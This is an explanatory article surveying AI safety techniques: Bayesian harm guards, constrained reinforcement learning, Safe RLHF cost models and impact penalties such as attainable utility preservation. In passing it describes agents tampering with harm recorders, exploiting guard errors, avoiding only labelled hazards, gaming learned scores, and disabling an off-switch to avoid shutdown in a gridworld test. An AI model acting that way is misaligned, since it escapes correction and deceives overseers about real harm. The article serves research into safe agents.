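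The researchers argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence, and they compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge builders could measure loads and materials directly, while nobody has comparable measurements of how a city's residents will respond to an AI system's advice.

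The objection that the world is too complicated to model is especially strong in biology. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker compares the modelling required to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and notes that the function of much human RNA is still unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept that perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

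Besides pointing out that every safety strategy rests on assumptions, they give two replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. That is sound, and the robust shield does it for small worlds, but a guarantee can weaken until it permits nothing useful. The second is that an AI could be seriously dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require a world predictable enough for an accurate model to exist.

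This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent can succeed without an accurate initial forecast by watching what happens and correcting its course. Its knowledge may also sit in network weights that no verifier can read. And many harms need no elaborate plan, since deleting the only copy of a dataset takes one command. The argument shows that some accurate models are possible, but a verifier needs one that people can inspect and that also covers side effects the AI never considered.

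Another objection in the FAR.AI talk is that people would not accept formally verified tools in place of generally capable AI, because the tools would be uncompetitive. Better AI could ease this problem by making proofs and models easier to write, but someone would still have to measure the cells, roads or people that the models describe.

### A bound from many world models

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guard that keeps a list of theories about how the world works rather than committing to one world model. It gives each theory a prior, a probability assigned before any data arrive. It then updates the priors to posteriors, which rise for theories that predicted the data well and fall for the others. The paper compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that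 member, so the guard follows the most pessimistic member who is still plausible.

Suppose the list contains three theories, which put the risk of the short route at 1%, 10% and 30%, and have equal priors. After ten safe trips, their posteriors are about 71%, 27% and 2%. The average predicted risk is then 4.1%, so a guard that used the average would allow the route under a 5% limit, even if the true risk is 10%.

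The cautious guard instead goes down the list from the most probable theory to the least. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posteriors of that theory and all those above it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $D$ the data, $x$ the situation and proposed action, $H = 1$ the event of harm, and $K$ the set of theories kept. If $\alpha < \delta\, P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

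$$P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le \max_{\tau \in K} P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau, D)$$

at every step. The proof relies on the fact that data generated by the true theory seldom count heavily against it. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its posterior never drops below $\delta$ times its prior, so the guard never removes it from the list. In the example, 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ below about 0.017. The pessimistic theory just qualifies, the bound is 30%, and the guard refuses the route.

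The guard's weak point is that the true theory must be on its list. Suppose the real risk is 15% and 1,000 trips produce 150 accidents. The 10% theory fits those records far better than either of the others, so the guard assigns it a probability close to 1. Further data only raise that probability, even though 10% is too low.

A longer list reduces this danger but makes the guard stricter, because each theory's prior shrinks and $\alpha$ must shrink with it. Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a payout exceeded a limit. There were 1,024 possible settings, so 95% confidence would need $\alpha$ below 0.00005. When $\alpha$ was close to zero, the guard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. The agent died often when $\alpha$ was close to 1. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the theories,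 so the bound gave no clear practical advantage in this test.

The guard also needs data about harm, which come from some recording process. While the recorder works, a theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. If the recorder fails or the agent tampers with it, the data start to favour the wrong theory. The researchers partly address this by keeping both theories on the list and counting tampering as a harm, which could lead the guard to block the first attempt to tamper.

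Bengio and colleagues leave several other problems open. Exact posteriors usually take too much computation, so a neural network would have to estimate them, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues also set no limit on how much the guard might overestimate harm.

### Where the work stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas was meant to be a British government programme led by Dalrymple. In early 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. ARIA planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning for this, but its *Safeguarded AI* page now lists that part as cancelled.

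ARIA (2025) attributed the decision to frontier AI advancing faster than the programme's designers had expected, not to a failure of the guarantees. In 2026 the agency also shifted the main focus of the applications branch to cybersecurity, according to an update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The branch had aimed to put AI with quantitative guarantees in charge of physical systems. Proofs are easier for software because a program's code already describes much of what it will do, whereas a model of a physical system has to be built from measurements.

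## Constrained reinforcement learning and its hazard signal

Shields need a model of the world, either written in advance or estimated from samples, but constrained reinforcement learning does not. Each time the agent causes harm, it receives a cost, a number separate from its reward that labels the hazard after the event. The agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost below a limit.

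### A limit on average cost

The formal setting is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function and a limit $d$ to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ collects in an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish, and let $J_C(\pi)$ be its average total cost. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

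The transition probabilities are part of the definition, but neither the agent nor its designer has to know them. The designer chooses $d$, and something in the environment has to report the cost at every step.

Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the penalty for each harm, while a simpler approach would subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

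The right penalty for unsafe behavior is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle wider than its safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward and spent a great deal of time outside the safe zone. With a weight of 5, it mostly stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward.

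### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The standard way to find the fine automatically is the Lagrangian method. It replaces the constrained problem with a single score,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ is the fine per unit of cost. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records the rewards and costs. It changes the policy to raise the score at the current weight, and then updates the weight itself:

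$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big).$$

Here $\hat{J}_C$ is the average cost measured in the batch and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises when this cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

Suppose a trip earns 1 by the short route from the earlier sections and 0.8 by the long one, an accident has a cost of 1, and the limit is 0.05 accidents per trip. The short route is then worth $1 - 0.10\lambda$ and the long one $0.8 - 0.01\lambda$, so the agent prefers the short route until $\lambda$ passes about 2.2. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\alpha$ is 10, each batch on the short route adds $10 \times (0.10 - 0.05) = 0.5$ to $\lambda$. After five batches $\lambda$ is 2.5 and the agent switches to the long route. The average cost per trip drops to 0.01, so the next batch lowers $\lambda$ by 0.4 to 2.1, and the agent switches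 back.

From then on the weight stays around 2.2. Over many batches the agent takes the short route 4/9 of the time. The Lagrangian method therefore needs only accident counts to reach the same share that the shield calculated from the known risks.

But it can count accidents only after they happen. With 1,000 trips in a batch, the first five batches produce about 500 accidents, twice the number the limit allows. Any later batch on the short route still has a 10% risk of an accident per trip. A neural network would change its behaviour more gradually than this toy agent, but its policies during training aren't guaranteed to meet the limit either.

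Constrained policy optimization, introduced by Achiam and colleagues, is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. Each update searches only policies near the current one, where the algorithm's predictions should be reliable, for the most rewarding change that it predicts will keep the cost within $d$. The algorithm computes the penalty weight from scratch each time, so the weight can't lag behind the agent's behaviour. If the policy is already too far over the limit, the update only reduces cost, regardless of reward.

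The paper proves a limit on how far one ideal update can overshoot. With future costs discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step,

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest permitted change of policy and $\epsilon$ is the most that the new policy's choice of action in any one state changes the expected future cost. The bound is loose. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. A cost of at most 1 per step, discounted at that rate, can never add up to more than 100, so the bound rules nothing out unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.07.

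In the experiments, the algorithm did better than its bound and held costs close to the limit. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit eventually but exceeded it during training. On the circle task, it roughly met the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and its costs rose faster than the penalty weight. Achiam and colleagues tried starting the weight at 1,000 on simpler tasks, which kept the agent safe but could substantially reduce its reward.

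### Safety Gym

That ranking didn't last. In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei reported the first results in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a cluttered space whose layout changes every episode. Three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 constrained environments. Each step on which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or touching a fragile vase, counts as 1 toward a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so the robot could be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps.

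The results below are averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores cost, scores 1. TRPO is another standard algorithm.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

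The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit but lost most of the reward, while constrained policy optimization kept most of the reward but stayed well over the limit. Ray and colleagues attribute its failure to meet the limit to errors in the approximations that make the algorithm practical. They had also left out a learned predictor of failures that the 2017 experiments used as a safety margin. On the four-legged robot, PPO with a Lagrangian earned almost no reward, although the unconstrained version had learned to walk.

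Training took 10 million steps for the two simpler robots and 100 million for the four-legged one. An agent that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would have been unsafe on 250,000 steps with a simpler robot and 2.5 million with the four-legged one. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard methods of this kind "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

### Causing the harm in a simulator

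Defenders of the approach can reply that these collisions hurt no one if the agent learns in a simulator before it reaches the real world, because its early mistakes waste only computing time. This is true if the simulator behaves like the world in every way that affects safety and the agent stops learning by trial and error once it leaves the simulator.

However, a simulator is itself a model of the dynamics, so it requires much of the knowledge that the method was supposed to do without. This requirement is still weaker than a shield's, because a simulator only has to run, whereas a shield's algorithm has to analyse every possible response. Developers can often meet the weaker requirement for robot physics. Ray and colleagues expect simulation to fail for very complex systems and for AI that deals with people, and they predict that developers will then train agents directly in the real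 world, where early harm matters most.

A simulator must also assign the right costs. In the toy cleanup, engineers could let the agent practise on a duplicate of the file server, where deletions do no damage. But the duplicate assigns no cost to deleting a colleague's only copy of a dataset unless somebody has recorded which datasets have no other copy.

### Averages and missing labels

An average cost of 25 can mean 25 unsafe steps in every episode, or 39 episodes with no unsafe steps and one in which all 1,000 steps are unsafe, since $1{,}000/40 = 25$. The first policy may scrape a few vases on each run and the second may wreck the room, but the constraint does not distinguish between them.

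Instead of average cost, designers can limit the probability of a high total cost or the average cost of the worst episodes, both of which Ray and colleagues mention. A limit on the average cost of the worst fortieth of episodes would distinguish the two policies, which would score 25 and 1,000. It would also need more data, because the batches for the simpler robots held only 30 episodes, and nearly half of those batches would contain no bad episode.

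Rare harms cause the same difficulty for an ordinary average. If the permitted risk is one disaster in 1,000 episodes, a policy with ten times that risk still has a 74% chance of completing a batch of 30 episodes without a disaster, and the algorithm lowers the penalty after each such batch. This may partly explain why both standard methods earned less reward than the 2025 shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues at permitted risks between 0.1% and 5%. The researchers suspect that these methods learn slowly when the safety requirement is strict.

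Missing labels are more dangerous. If only half of all hazards are labelled with a cost and the agent meets both halves equally often, a measured cost of 25 means a true cost of 50. But optimization makes the agent meet them unequally, because the fine gives it a reason to avoid only the labelled ones. Suppose the agent starts with 200 unsafe steps per episode, 100 of each kind, so that its measured cost is 100. If it replaces 75 steps through labelled hazards with 75 through unlabelled ones, the training records show a successful run with a measured cost of 25, but the true cost is still 200.

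Some Safety Gym tasks contain such hazards by design. The easier navigation tasks include a vase, and the easier pushing tasks a pillar, that the robot can hit without adding to the cost signal. Training on these tasks gives the robot no incentive to avoid them unless they slow it down.

Experiments from 2026 show that a policy trained to limit its average cost can still break the safety rule in every episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* tests its shield and the two standard methods, constrained policy optimization and PPO with a Lagrangian, on the same ten tasks and reports the probability of avoiding every violation. At the end of training, the shield was perfectly safe. Constrained policy optimization scored between 0.90 and 1, reaching 1 on two tasks, and PPO with a Lagrangian scored below 0.15 on six. On one obstacle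 course, PPO with a Lagrangian earned 34.2 points to the shield's 22.9 but broke the safety rule in every episode. On a road task, it also broke the rule in every episode and earned no more reward than the shield.

The comparison favours the shield because it started with a backup controller and a safe region, while the other methods had only their cost signal. A policy can also satisfy a limit on the average while committing a small violation in every episode. But the stricter measure is the relevant one for harms that nobody can tolerate even once.

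### Learning the costs from people

Critics object that somebody still has to write the cost function in constrained reinforcement learning, and that errors in it can make the agent unsafe. Ray and colleagues answer that a cost function can be learned from human judgements, just as a reward function can. They add that a learned prohibition should transfer between tasks better than a learned goal, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

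*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) puts this into practice for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and engineers train the first model to score well with the second. Usually one score covers everything, but Dai and colleagues had their paid annotators judge safety and helpfulness separately. The annotators labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a detailed answer to a question about how to become a serial killer might rank above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

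A reward model learned from the first ranking. A cost model learned from the second ranking and the safety labels, and it gives harmful responses a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. The researchers wanted every response to score zero or less. Because this is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, they constrained the average score and used the Lagrangian method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to images, gives the update of the penalty weight as

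$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, J_C,$$

with $J_C$ estimated from a moving average of the cost model's scores. Working with the logarithm keeps the weight positive.

Harm early in training is a small problem here, because the responses go to the scoring models and annotators, not the public. After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small model, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as more helpful. The researchers tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, and none worked as well as the adjustable weight.

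From the second round, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added these to the training data. This search for unlabelled hazards helps only with those the attackers think of. The labels are also noisy. In the last round, the cost model agreed with the annotators' safety labels on 86% of test responses, and the annotators agreed with one another about safety only 67% of the time.

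The average cost hides more in this setting than in Safety Gym. A careful step in Safety Gym has a cost of 0 and can't cancel a collision, but a very harmless response here has a negative cost, which can cancel the positive cost of a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one response has a cost of −10 and another +5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second response is harmful. To fix this, they count every negative cost as zero in the penalty, so that only harmful responses affect it.

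Peng and colleagues also checked the models with two different judges. A cost model from the Safe RLHF project rated 91% of responses from the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B as safe, while GPT-4 rated 51% as safe. For Peng and colleagues' own version, the figures were 96% and 72%. The two evaluations used largely different prompts, and the original Alpaca-7B also did worse with GPT-4 (24% against 44%), so harder prompts or a stricter judge must explain part of the gap. Still, the cost model that rated their version more favourably had also supplied its training signal. Training against a learned score can also reward meaningless text, and Peng and colleagues had to tune their method to prevent this.

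Later work mostly changes the constraint and keeps the cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds one that holds with a chosen confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the language model generates its response, without changing the model's weights. A guarantee about the cost model's scores limits real harm only as far as those scores are accurate, because a harmful response that the cost model rates as safe satisfies all of these constraints.

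### Inferring constraints from behaviour

People can also reveal constraints without labelling anything. If skilled drivers who want to arrive quickly all go around a field, crossing it probably has a drawback that the reward leaves out. An algorithm can search for prohibitions that would explain why demonstrators passed up an easier option, so nobody has to cause the harm in order to label it.

Demonstrations are stronger evidence of a rule when the forbidden action is more tempting. Suppose 20 drivers avoid the field, and each would have crossed it half the time if that were allowed. The chance that all 20 would avoid it without a rule is about one in a million. If each would have crossed it only 5% of the time, that chance is 36%, and the demonstrations are weak evidence of any rule. Demonstrations are therefore good at revealing rules against common shortcuts, but they provide little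 evidence about actions that hardly anyone would consider and an agent might discover.

Sparse feedback requires a little more from people. In the 2025 robot study described earlier, a person stopped the robot only when its run became unsafe. Stopping a run takes little effort, but it doesn't identify which of the preceding actions caused the danger, and it depends on the person seeing the danger in time. If an agent deletes the only copy of a dataset and a colleague discovers the loss three weeks later, it is too late to stop the run. Unless somebody traces the loss back to the agent, the deletion stays in the training data with a cost of zero.

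## Penalties on an agent's impact

Constrained reinforcement learning has no signal to learn from when nobody reports a deleted dataset. An impact penalty lowers the agent's score for any large or irreversible change, whether or not anyone has labelled the change as harmful, so designers would not have to list everything people value. In an extreme example from AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, the penalty should prevent an AI from taking control of the power supply to help maximize its objective.

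People may also agree about impact more easily than about value. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) remark that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact but disagreed about whether it was a good idea.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

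$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. An agent crossing a room might break a vase that stands on the shortest path, while an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. The shortcut adds much less reward than the omelette, so a suitable $\beta$ can discourage breaking the vase and still allow breaking the eggs.

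### Counting the states still within reach

One simple deviation measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. This fails because the first irreversible change raises the penalty to its maximum, so the penalty is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state the agent could still bring about. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

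$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and the discount $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at $y$ and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss across all states $x$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$, compared with the baseline:

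$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x),\, 0\big).$$

Suppose a file server holds 100 datasets, each either intact or permanently lost, and deletions take no time. With everything intact, the agent can bring about all $2^{100}$ combinations. Deleting one dataset puts half of them out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. The penalty rises to 0.75 for two deletions and 0.999 for ten, and the eleventh deletion adds less than 0.0005. Deleting all 100 datasets therefore carries about twice the penalty of deleting one, but almost the same penalty as deleting ten.

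The penalty also treats all datasets alike, so losing a scratch file counts as much as losing a colleague's only copy of their data. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others and learning the weights from human feedback, but this would require some of the knowledge of values that the penalty was meant to make unnecessary. Whether a loss is permanent also depends on the system the agent works in, since many deletions are reversible if the system can be rolled back.

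### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. These are extra reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$, which may have nothing to do with the task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward for goal $i$ that the agent could expect to collect, with later rewards discounted, if it took action $a$ now and pursued only that goal afterwards. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent

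$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator, called the scale, removes the arbitrary units of the auxiliary goals. If each dataset on the server had its own auxiliary goal, the penalty for the eleventh deletion would be about as large as the penalty for the first.

Suppose an agent can archive a folder (action A) or delete it (action B). One auxiliary goal is to run other jobs on the server, and the other is to rerun a colleague's analysis of the data in the folder. The weight is 1 and the scale is $10 + 10 = 20$.

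| Action | Task reward | Value for other jobs | Value for the analysis | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A: archive | 1.0 | 10 | 9 | 1/20 | 0.95 |
| B: delete | 1.3 | 10 | 2 | 8/20 | 0.90 |

The agent archives the folder, even though deleting it would earn more task reward and nobody has marked deletion as harmful. But if the designer leaves out the analysis goal, both penalties fall to zero, the agent deletes the folder for a score of 1.3, and nothing in the calculation shows that a goal is missing.

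The result also depends on the weight and the baseline. A weight below about 0.86 makes deletion the better choice, and a weight above 20 makes the agent do nothing. If a scheduled job will delete the folder tonight, the baseline values under inaction might be 10 and 2. Archiving then scores only $1.0 - 7/12$, or about 0.42, because the penalty counts saving data that would otherwise have disappeared, while deletion scores the full 1.3. AUP therefore still relies on knowledge of what matters, which designers supply when they choose the goals, baseline and weight.

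Turner and colleagues argue that designers need not choose the goals well, because the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. Breaking an expensive machine in a factory, for example, makes it harder to produce almost anything. If abilities are linked in this way, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will often preserve what people care about. In a small gridworld, a simulated world made of squares, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it could not be recovered.

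### What the agent's actions are compared with

Krakovna and colleagues built two of their gridworlds to expose bad baselines. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, in which the sushi is uneaten, agents with relative reachability or AUP penalties take the dish off the belt. This is interference, in which an agent prevents a change made by someone else because the penalty counts that change against the agent.

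A baseline in which the agent has never acted avoids that problem but can lead to offsetting. In the other world, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, many agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Agents without a penalty did well in both worlds, so the penalty caused the bad behaviour.

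The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the agent's current state. Relative reachability and AUP both behaved well with this baseline in these two worlds and in a third that required moving a box. However, the researchers tried up to eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that performed best on a hidden score of the designer's true preferences. A designer without such a score would have to find the weight some other way.

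Comparing single steps also misses delayed effects. Turner and colleagues tested an agent that will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount of 0.996. Disabling the switch now makes this goal worth $1/(1 - 0.996) = 250$. Doing nothing now leaves it worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, even though the agent would lose almost all of the 250 if it never disabled the switch.

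The remedy is to simulate several more steps of inaction after each alternative. The agent is then still on in one simulation and off in the other, and the penalty includes the full difference. The simulations require a model of the dynamics, which shields also need. The version of AUP with a perfect model passed all five of the researchers' gridworld tests, while the version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

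The earlier form of relative reachability also failed that test, because it penalizes only lost options and staying switched on loses none. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a penalty also discourages improvements. Relative reachability failed the vase test too, because it used the older inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with AUP's design choices, so the results don't show that counting goals is better than counting states.

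Even the stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing is safe. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill makes no difference compared with a crash. The same problem arises halfway through a database migration.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that some offsetting is good. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline and simulated inaction, the agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door. Closing the door does not reverse that penalty, so the agent has no incentive to do so.

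One proposal is to return to the older inaction baseline, which encourages the agent to close the door, and keep rewarding the finished task so that the agent has no reason to undo it. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task could also outweigh the penalty for new side effects, and that an agent that keeps collecting rewards has a reason to avoid being shut down. They suggest using a causal graph to separate the results of the task, which the agent should leave alone, from the steps it took to get there, which it may undo. Somebody would have to supply that graph, and Lindner and colleagues do not settle how the idea would work for tasks without a clear end.

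### From gridworlds to SafeLife

*Conservative Agency* tested AUP in worlds with only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for jobs such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. It can damage green patterns along the way, but this does not affect its reward.

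Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to these worlds, which have billions of states. Learning values for random goals would have taken far too much experience, so they used a single learned auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which served as the reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning the value of this reward before training on the real task with the AUP penalty.

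The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final green cells with those that would have been there without the agent. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO |
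| Build patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO |

These results support the idea that one uninformative goal can stand in for many, but they are uneven. In a separate comparison of settings on the easiest task, the standard version of AUP caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than the 28% found earlier. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the reverse of the gridworld result, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

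A cruder penalty, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state, protected the green cells better than AUP on two of the three tasks where no cells appeared at random, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells did appear at random, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered and usually earned no reward, because the world kept departing from its starting state whatever the agent did. AUP's advantage was clearest when the agent was not the only source of change.

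### What counts as a change

SafeLife's researchers could describe its whole world as a grid of cells, but nobody has an equally complete description of an office or a city. A description that is too detailed makes every action seem to have an enormous impact. Lifting a finger slightly disturbs the air, and the disturbance can eventually alter the weather. Lindner and colleagues warn that a penalty on such effects would either stop the agent from acting or, if given less weight, fail to separate ordinary disturbances from serious harm. More accurate prediction makes the problem worse, because the agent can foresee more of its effects.

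An impact penalty that describes the world only by its large objects can still misjudge which effects matter. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI calculates that its actions will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. People care more about lives than about orbits, so a useful measure of impact has to include some information about what people value.

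Lindner and colleagues make a similar point with a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight can shut the plant down but can't make the controller prefer the reaction that releases oxygen.

The description can also leave out effects that matter. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents in situations where reading something can prevent a change they need to make later, and this can't be undone within the episode. A penalty based only on changes to files would not count this effect, because reading a file doesn't change it.

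In reply, researchers have suggested that the penalty could track a very large set of features that people recognize, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. They have also suggested that it could compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's action, instead of two exact futures, so that most random disturbances would cancel out. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this second idea in 2021.

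Naiff and Goel argue that learning what people consider impactful is still easier than learning everything they value. If people disagree, the guard can treat an action as high-impact whenever anybody would. Overestimating impact only makes the agent less useful, which is how a safety mechanism should fail. But a missing feature always leads to an underestimate, which reduces safety. AUP can also miss impact because it measures the agent's own abilities. If the agent created a second, independent agent or persuaded a person to act, the penalty might not count what that other agent or person could then do.

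According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), work on language-model agents has mostly dealt with risky actions by testing for them, though one recent guard blocks tool calls that are hard to reverse. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on agents that could do each other favours, some of which damaged an absent team's work. Among favours designed as traps, the penalty cut the share that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the teams asking for help fell by the same seven points. The penalty applied to favours that harmed the absent team, so it depended on hazard labels and was not a general measure of impact.

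### A weight that responds to losses

Finding a good weight is hard even with a good measure. In the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal worthless, so the agent's net reward for finishing was $1 - \lambda$. With a weight $\lambda$ above 1, it never finished. Designers can start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues note that a single reduction may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks a version of AUP strictly above the task reward, rather than trading the two off evenly, and below obedience, access to the off-switch and truthfulness.

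Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight change while the agent is working. Their method, calibrated collective oversight, also replaces AUP's value functions with arbitrary scores from a group of overseers, so nobody has to calculate what the agent could achieve for each auxiliary goal. The overseers can be smaller language models, simple rules or anything else that returns a number.

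At each step, the main agent gives every candidate action $a$ a utility $U(s,a)$. One candidate is the baseline $a_0$, which also serves as the safe fallback. Each overseer $i$ gives each candidate a score $q_i(s,a)$, and the penalty is the total difference from the baseline's scores:

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|.$$

The system carries out the action with the highest value of $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\, \Delta(s,a)$. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, which measures how harmful the action turned out to be, and updates the weight:

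$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

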